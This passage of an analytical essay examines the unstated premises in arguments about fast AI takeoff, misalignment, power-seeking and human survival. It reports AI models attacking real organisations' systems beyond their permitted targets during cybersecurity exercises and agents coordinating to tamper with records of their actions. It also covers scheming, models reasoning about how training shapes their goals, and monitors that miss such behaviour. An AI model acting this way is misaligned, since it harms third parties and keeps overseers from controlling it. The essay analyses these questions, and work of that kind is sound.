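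*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be direct evidence for F4, F5 and F6, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz also reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the acceleration seems to have surprised even people who study it closely.

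A doubling in speed supports F2 but doesn't establish F3. If a company suddenly gains a lot of automated labour, progress speeds up whatever the value of r. If r is below 1, progress then slows again unless something else keeps adding labour or compute. A rate of progress that kept rising without faster growth in staff or compute would be evidence for F3. Acceleration can also have other causes. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on its capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and well before AI did much research.

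A hidden premise about compute affects how we interpret evidence of how much AI helps researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. She reasons that because progress comes from more training compute as well as better software, software progress would have to be perhaps two to three times as fast. She then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so she squares that figure to get a required speedup of four to nine times for researchers. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises the figure to about ten.

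Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that doubling progress would require making employees about five times more productive. It also quotes an earlier Anthropic estimate that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the help the company was seeing, which the post interprets as about 40 times. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, no amount of extra labour would double progress. We therefore can't infer much about takeoff speed from a report that AI makes researchers ten times faster unless we also know how much those researchers depend on compute.

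### The gradualist argument

The argument that AI will spread slowly, because technology always has, relies on past cases. Its best-known recent defence is the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and people's adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades because organisations have to change how they work. Electricity, for example, did little for factory productivity until owners redesigned the buildings around it, decades after the first power stations opened.

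People usually draw two further conclusions from slow adoption, that takeoff will be slow and that there will be time to deal with any dangers. Filling the gaps gives this:

- G1: Past technologies took decades to spread through the economy.
- G2: [AI resembles them in whatever made them slow.]
- G3: [AI cannot improve very quickly until it has spread widely.]
- G4: [AI cannot do enormous harm until it has spread widely.]
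- G5: [People will use the extra time to intervene.]

G1 and G2 support the conclusion that AI will spread slowly. The conclusion that takeoff will be slow also requires G3, and reassurance about catastrophe requires G4 and G5.

G2 is partly right. Chan and colleagues accept that even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because people would still have to run experiments, build supply chains and comply with regulations. But a business that already uses an AI model can often switch to a better one without changing much else, whereas a factory had to replace its machinery to use electricity well. The choice of past cases matters too, since electricity and the steam engine suggest a slower pace than smartphone apps do.

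G3 is the weakest of the unstated premises. The feedback argument is about AI companies, which both make and use the systems, so they can automate their own research without waiting for hospitals or law firms. Anthropic adopted AI for coding very quickly, with the share of its code written by AI rising from a few per cent to over 80% in 16 months. This is weak evidence about other industries, because AI companies are unusually keen users and know their own work unusually well. A gradualist could defend G3 by arguing that AI learns from widespread use, or that companies need revenue from customers to pay for compute, but would then have to show that the need for use or revenue limits research.

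The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the feedback argument more directly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), arguing among other things that ideas get harder to find and that a single bottleneck can hold back growth. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists him among the critics who think such arguments rely on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the AI researcher François Chollet also argues that diminishing returns or more fundamental constraints prevent AI from rapidly advancing beyond human control.

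Thorstad is right that people who predict an explosion have to support F3, and for a long time they offered little evidence for it. But his objections also have unstated premises. "Ideas are getting harder to find" shows that β is above zero, but progress slows only if β is also greater than λ. In the past, the number of researchers grew much more slowly than it would if better software could create more of them. A bottleneck also has to bind early to prevent an explosion. One that stops progress after software has become a thousand times better would come too late.

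G4 looks doubtful after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues write that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The agents did limited damage, but no customer had to adopt them first.

G5 depends on people as much as on AI. Slow change gives them more chances to intervene, but they may disagree about whether there is a problem or what to do about it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making society more resilient, which is good advice if slow adoption leaves enough time to follow it. AI research could also accelerate sharply inside a few companies while most workplaces adopted AI slowly, which would give outsiders less warning than the gradualist argument suggests.

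### From fast progress to catastrophe

To get from "progress will explode" to catastrophe, an argument needs at least the further premise that safeguards will not keep pace. In its review of Anthropic, METR considered the speed of progress and the risk of catastrophe separately, and judged the risk low despite the signs of acceleration.

Whether safeguards can keep pace probably depends on the kind of danger. Chan and colleagues expect that attack and defence can speed up together in cybersecurity, where both are largely digital. Defence is harder in biology, because a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. AI systems may also become harder to control, since people who no longer do the research may lose the expertise they need to spot faults. Ord adds that larger jumps between models would give society less opportunity to learn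 from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones, and that a single misaligned system could corrupt all its successors. But AI could also accelerate safety research, and it may become superhuman in a few fields long before it is superhuman in general.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a company's ability to meet both a risk limit and a deadline can depend on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, a regulator limits the monthly risk that people will irreversibly lose control of AI. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If the company devotes all its compute to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The company can take at most 30 months to develop the model, so safety research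 must be at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. His estimate of that productivity comes from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

In the same scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. It falls to 8% under a policy of doing safety research first, if that research is just productive enough for the policy to work. These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts. Gan finds some reason for hope in an argument by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that current models help safety researchers achieve much more than before. Even if Amodei is right, capabilities research might speed up by more.

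Gan's model also reveals a premise in the popular view that slower progress is safer. He separates the danger of creating a more powerful model from the danger of having one in operation. Slowing down leaves the first danger unchanged and adds months of exposure to the second. A slower takeoff is therefore safer only if people use the time to learn something that protects them. People who expect catastrophe must also assume that we could not recover from the first serious failure, since otherwise falling behind for a while would not be fatal.

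The table gives a possible test for each of the main premises, using the weaker forms of F1 and F6. These tests would be most useful if both sides agreed on thresholds in advance.

| Premise | Who denies or doubts it | What observation would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The share of AI research that only people can do will keep shrinking quickly | Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to keep directing and supervising AI | Whether the same tasks still need people after several generations of models |
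| Returns to research effort are above 1 | Thorstad and Chollet | Whether progress keeps accelerating without faster growth in staff or compute |
| There will be enough compute for experiments | Whitfill and Wu, if experiments must grow with the largest models | How often improvements found in small experiments also work in the largest models |
| Unavoidable delays will be short | Ord doubts that they can approach zero | Companies' records of how long each generation takes to design and train |
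| Returns will stay high for long enough | Ord thinks progress could level off well below the ultimate limits | Whether new estimates of r fall as models improve |
| AI cannot improve quickly until it has spread widely | Chan and colleagues | Whether AI companies' research speeds up while other industries change little |
| People will use a slow takeoff to intervene | Some of those who expect catastrophe | What companies and governments change after a serious incident, and how soon |
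| Safeguards will not keep pace | Amodei is more hopeful | Whether developers fix newly discovered failures before the next generation of models arrives |

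## Unstated premises in arguments about misalignment

A fast takeoff would be much less worrying if the systems it produced did what people wanted. The standard argument that they won't goes like this:

- M1: People will build advanced AI systems that pursue goals.
- M2: Training does not reliably give these systems the goals their developers intend.
- M3: Most unintended goals would give a system reason to seek power.
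- M4: Advanced systems that seek power could succeed.
- M5: People will not correct them in time.
- C: Advanced AI systems will permanently disempower people.

Versions of the argument differ over M5. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a wiki page that sets out a strong form of the argument, replaces M5 with an assumption of "inaction", meaning that nobody makes a special effort to reduce the risk. This assumption is reasonable in an argument meant to help people decide whether to make such an effort, but it limits the conclusion to what would happen without one. Anyone who quotes that conclusion as a forecast is assuming M5 without defending it.

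Even with M5, the stated premises don't establish C. According to M2, good goals aren't guaranteed, but C requires bad goals to be likely. A system can have the reason to seek power described in M3 and not act on it. M4 depends on the assumption that the abilities a system needs to defeat people won't also improve its goals. M5 depends on the assumption that people won't learn enough from weaker systems to get the stronger ones right.

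### Counting the possible goals

People often argue that unintended goals are likely by counting possible goals. They argue that developers want only a few goals, but a huge variety of others could lead a system to behave well in training, so training will probably produce one of the others. Carlsmith made an argument like this about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to pursue its own.

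Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning leads to a conclusion known to be false. A neural network trained on examples could in principle learn any rule that fits them, including rules that give nonsense everywhere else. The nonsense rules vastly outnumber the useful ones, so by this reasoning networks should nearly always memorise their examples and fail on new ones. In one experiment, networks learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems, and the number of rules that fit all 992 examples is about 430 million digits long. Almost all of those rules get most other sums wrong, yet the networks solved sums they had never seen.

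Networks can learn the bad rules. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were almost perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training produced a network that was right on 98.5% of new examples, even though many of the bad solutions were close by.

The counting argument needs the premise that training picks a goal roughly as if drawing it at random from a list. This relies on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour one. But the resulting probabilities depend on how the possibilities are listed. Belrose and Pope mention a standard puzzle about a factory that makes cubes of unknown size. If the sides can be up to 2 centimetres long, the chance that the next cube's side is under 1 centimetre is 50% when we spread the probability evenly over lengths, but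 12.5% when we spread it evenly over volumes. There is no agreed way to list goals either.

A count becomes useful only with a measure, which gives each goal a weight according to how readily training produces it. Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals and developers intend one of them:

| How much more readily training produces the intended goal than any other single goal | Chance of an unintended goal |
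|---|---|
| Equally readily | 99.9% |
| 1,000 times | 50% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.1% |

Defenders of counting accept that the goals should be weighted, not counted equally. In the comments on the essay, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth argue for a corrected count. Other commenters explain that a simple rule corresponds to many more settings of a network than a complicated one, so a count of settings correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. One of these commenters says the same count may still predict unintended goals, because a capable system with almost any goal would do best by giving the right answers during training.

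This seems to me the weak point of the comparison with addition.

Researchers know that networks don't just memorise their training examples because networks that did would fail when tested on new ones. A scheming system would pass this test, so good results on new examples are better evidence of what a system can do than of what it is aiming at. This difference matters only for systems that can understand their situation and plan ahead. Deception also takes extra computation, which may make training less likely to produce it.

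Developers can sometimes change what a program learns by making a small change to its training data. Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to head right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to fix this. But the researchers could see what had gone wrong, and a developer might not be able to if the model were scheming.

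Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming can't by itself justify such a low figure. They also need the premise that training selects against schemers, which they defend only briefly. One of their reasons is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. This reason is relevant to the premise, but it is much too weak to support a figure as low as 0.1%.

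They also question whether there is anything definite to count, because they see an AI system's "goal" as just a summary of how it behaves. A believer could accept this and restate M2 as the claim that training doesn't reliably make systems behave as intended in unfamiliar situations. This version is easier to defend, but it makes M3 harder to reach, because a collection of habits may have no overall purpose that more power would serve.

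### From a reason to an attempt

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some means, such as money, information and staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals will pursue them. Thorstad finds three claims in it that people tend to run together:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

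Writers usually defend the claim that power is useful, then rely on the claim about disempowerment. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument therefore needs a premise about how single-minded AI systems will be.

Misalignment doesn't supply that premise unless it is severe. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would worry about it. Thorstad says misalignment would be bad enough if a system gave far too little weight to people losing power, or if it valued something else so much that the gain outweighed their loss. He thinks the known failures of training are far less severe. One program was rewarded for seeing fewer tomatoes that needed water, so it put a bucket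 over its head. Another was supposed to use keys to open chests but learned to collect the keys instead. Many of these examples involve very simple systems. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is also sceptical. According to Tarsney (2025), he finds that some goals are useful to most agents but doesn't think power is one of them. Tarsney's paper, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea against both critics.

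In Tarsney's framework, an agent judges a position by the best prospect it can reach from there. We represent our ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing them at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. This makes power attractive, as a simple case shows. Suppose one choice keeps n outcomes within reach and another leads to a single different outcome. Each of the n + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the chance that it prefers to keep its options open is n/(n + 1), which is 67% when n is 2 and 99% when n is 99.

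Most real options are hard to rank by power. Wealth and political office, for example, each let an agent do things that the other doesn't, and nobody can say which gives it more useful power without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank every pair of options. He argues that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. That makes sense, since such power puts almost every outcome within reach. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts less about today's systems than about the ones that would be dangerous.

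Tarsney's result depends on drawing goals at random, which was also a problem for the counting argument, because developers try hard to give their systems goals that weigh against taking power. He deals with this by adding a separate premise, that developers can't be very confident before release that they have trained out the tendency to take power. He isn't sure how hard alignment will be, so he doesn't know how much weight the whole argument deserves.

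He also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning it scores every outcome on a single scale and always picks the option with the best average score. How far ahead it looks then depends on which outcomes it cares about. A system that cares only about finishing a report by Friday has no use for power next year. AI Impacts makes a related point about horses, which pursue goals in a limited way and are plausibly much more valuable to people than horses that zealously optimised for something would be. If useful AI systems turn out to be more like horses, M1 could be true without giving much support to M3.

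### Ability and good aims

Müller and Cannon's objection that "intelligence" changes its meaning between premises doesn't apply directly to this version, which never uses the word. But "advanced" could change its meaning in the same way. Replacing it with a list of abilities, as Carlsmith did, is safer. The question is then whether a system could have all those abilities and still keep bad goals.

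One reason Thorstad gives for doubting misalignment is that language models understand morality and human instructions well, so they are less likely to exploit a badly worded goal than the programs in older examples, which followed crude instructions literally. This argument depends on the premise that a system which understands what people want will act on it. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 found reasons to engage in price-fixing in a business test, although it had previously described the practice as unethical, so understanding is not always enough. People who expect misalignment have to assume that the gap between what systems understand and what they do will remain as systems become more capable, and a few lapses in current models can't establish that either.

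### What happened in Anthropic's tests

The best recent evidence about M2 comes from four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

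In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It thought at the time that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. That explanation relied on the premise that a model's written reasoning shows what it believes. In September, after a fuller assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims.

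Anthropic reran the models from various points in the incidents with the evidence changed. Clearer signs that the target was real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely affected what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

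Of the other models, one stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, though it carried on in most of the reruns. Another identified its target as a real company but attacked on the assumption that it had permission. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no permission.

These results support M2, since Anthropic had not intended to train reckless models. They don't show that the models had goals of their own, because Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight. The models pursued the goal they were given and gave too little weight to the harm. This is closer to what Thorstad describes than to a schemer's pursuit of secret goals, though the harm was far smaller than disempowerment.

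The evidence for M3 is weaker. Claude Mythos 5 pursued resources as a means to a goal when it tried to get money and accounts that it needed for its task. But the task was a single exercise, and nothing suggests that the model would have kept accumulating resources afterwards.

The evidence on M5 is mixed. Anthropic didn't find one incident from January 2026 until August. A new type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. But Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the same behaviour in tests. Anthropic also searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

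### Only one try

Some versions of the argument support M5 with the claim that people will get only one try. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that engineers normally learn from failures, but that nobody would survive a failure to align a superintelligence. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the first try will fail, since people sometimes succeed at the first full attempt after practising on easier versions of a problem. The argument also needs the premise that lessons from weaker systems won't carry over well enough.

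Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that this premise depends on a sudden leap in ability, which the book doesn't defend. If AI improves gradually, the last system too weak to take over will be very similar to the first one that could, and most of what people learned from the earlier system should apply to the later one.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap in AI abilities. However gradual progress is, at some point a system will be able to take over for the first time, and people will only have experience with systems that couldn't. The new system will have an option that earlier ones lacked, even if it is barely more capable than they were.

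This answer works well if the system has been scheming and waiting for its chance. It works less well for faults like recklessness, which show up long before a system could take over. The faults in Anthropic's incidents had appeared in milder forms in earlier models, and the company had described them. This supports learning from weaker systems, but Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal how severe the faults had become. The one-try argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that the dangerous systems will conceal their aims. A sudden leap would strengthen the argument by leaving less time to notice the other faults.

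### "Current models behave well, so later ones will"

This common argument for optimism is as incomplete as the argument for catastrophe. It needs premises about what the tests cover, how models behave outside them, and whether later models will resemble today's, as does the argument from passed safety tests in the discussion of premise audits.

Anthropic's incidents cast doubt on the premise about coverage and the claim that current models behave well. The company had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted targets. It has now added such a test but expects that other gaps remain.

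It is hard to check whether models behave the same way outside tests. OpenAI found that after a lot of training, its models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about how they were being assessed that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in a test. A model that recognises a safety test could behave well only while the test lasts. It could also behave worse than usual, if it wrongly decides that doing well means following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

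In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research describe an ability that would make this worse. They noticed that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally considers how its actions might affect later training, even though nobody had prompted it to and the tests didn't mention training. For instance, it sometimes reasons that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future. A misaligned model would need this kind of reasoning to protect its goals by behaving well until training was over.

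In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. The study therefore supports the claim that models can reason as a schemer would have to, but gives no evidence that this model has bad goals. An optimist could even find it reassuring that a model would try to keep good goals, though that depends on the model being right about what its developers want. Højmark and Newman think this habit of reasoning probably grew out of training in which models learned to reason about how to earn rewards, so other developers may find it in their models too.

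Some evidence supports the optimist's view that later models will behave well. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks changes to training are probably responsible. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to tell how they would behave in a real case. A trend over a few models is also weak evidence about how systems capable enough to take over would behave.

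### Which premise does a sceptic deny?

Sceptics often attack the argument for catastrophe without saying how they expect people to survive. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the argument to two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that they will then destroy humanity. They describe four ways one of the premises could fail. They later accepted a fifth, suggested by the philosopher Leonard Dung, in which aligned AI systems restrain misaligned ones.

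| Survival story | Premise denied | Who leans towards it | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough | M1 or M4 | People who think larger language models will never plan well | No other approach will succeed |
| People ban the dangerous research | M1 | Campaigners for a ban | Every country able to do the research will keep to the ban |
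| Powerful systems have no wish to destroy humanity | M2 or M3 | Thorstad; Belrose and Pope | Competition won't push developers towards more dangerous systems |
| People detect and disable dangerous systems | M5 | Eric Schmidt, who suggested turning the computers off | Detection and off switches will keep up with AI's abilities |
| Other AI systems restrain the dangerous ones | M5 | Yann LeCun | Enough capable systems will be aligned |

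The sorting is approximate. Thorstad, for example, criticises the case for catastrophe without predicting that people will survive. The sorting is still useful because each story has different weaknesses.

A ban probably wouldn't happen without a frightening accident. Cappelen and colleagues expect an accident to lead to a ban only if AI clearly caused it and developers couldn't easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. Anthropic's incidents did not meet that condition. The company believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, so they are easy to see as a set-up mistake.

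Survival through good goals requires less of developers than it may seem to, because a system only has to lack any wish to destroy people. A system interested only in mathematics would meet that condition, but it would be of little use to its developers, who would go back to work on systems that do what they want. Cappelen and colleagues also point out that companies want AI workers that promote one firm's interests against others', so these systems would be in conflict with some people even if training worked perfectly.

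Critics replied that conflict need not end in destruction, since countries have conflicting goals and rarely wipe each other out. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree, but answer that countries deter each other, which requires roughly comparable power. They add that an AI system has more reason to seek power if people constantly frustrate its goals and replace it with better models. M3 may therefore depend on a premise about how people treat AI systems, which neither side usually states.

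The case against relying on oversight depends on a long time horizon. Cappelen and colleagues consider survival over a few thousand years, in which small risks add up. If oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one such failure in 1,000 years is 63%. This assumes that the yearly risk doesn't fall. If it halved every decade, the chance over the same period would be about 2%. Cappelen and colleagues expect the risk to grow as AI improves, but someone who expects safety methods to improve faster can reject their conclusion without claiming that oversight is perfect.

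The story in which aligned systems restrain the others also depends on an unstated premise, that alignment failures are largely independent across systems. In a simple model that Cappelen and colleagues discuss, if each system has some chance of being aligned, a world with many systems will contain some that are on people's side and can bargain for a share of resources. But developers use similar training methods, so if those methods fail for one system, they may fail for nearly all of them, and people would have no allies to bargain for them.

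Cappelen and colleagues argue that anyone who dismisses the risk has to be unreasonably confident in these stories. The confidence required is less extreme than that suggests. With the original four stories, a risk of 1% requires each to have about a 68% chance of working if the ones before it have failed, and a risk of 0.1% requires about 82%. Neither figure sounds outlandish, but the condition makes a high estimate for oversight harder to justify. If no scientific barrier has limited AI, a ban has failed and the systems are badly misaligned, then oversight has to work against very capable opponents in a world that has already shown it can't cooperate. A sceptic who gives oversight 82% because it works well today makes the same mistake about conditioning that critics attribute to Carlsmith.

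Dung also noticed that a list of survival stories is never complete, so multiplying the chances that each one fails gives an upper bound on the risk, whereas Carlsmith's product gives a lower bound. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but doubt that they have missed much.

### Where the evidence stands

The table covers the premises of the standard argument, stated and unstated, and the main one behind the optimists' reply.

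| Premise | Status of the evidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| People will build advanced systems that pursue goals | Strong for systems that work on a task for many hours; weaker for systems with lasting goals of their own | Useful systems that stay narrow or undirected as they improve |
| Training does not reliably give the intended goals | Good: several Claude models caused harm their developer didn't intend | Several generations of models with almost no such failures, including in tests they can't recognise |
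| Seriously bad goals are likely | Unsettled: counting goals can't show it without a measure | Experiments on which goals training favours as models and data grow |
| Systems will seek power far beyond what a task needs | Little direct evidence: models have sought resources for a task, but not for later use | A model that gathers resources across unrelated tasks, or capable models that decline easy chances to |
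| Greater ability won't correct bad goals | Mixed: models understand ethics well but sometimes act against what they have said | Whether the gap between stated values and conduct narrows as models improve |
| Power-seeking systems could succeed | Doubtful for today's models: METR put the low risk down mainly to their limited capabilities | Tests of whether models can escape control and stay free despite a serious effort to stop them |
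| Lessons from weaker systems won't carry over | Mixed: milder faults came first, but tests missed how severe they had become | Whether tests on one generation predict the faults of the next |
| People will not correct systems in time | Mixed: new monitors work in tests, but one incident went unnoticed for months | How quickly developers find and fix failures as AI takes over more of their work |
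| Good behaviour in tests will continue outside them | Weak: tests have missed serious faults, and models can reason about being tested | Reliable ways to tell what a model believes about its situation |
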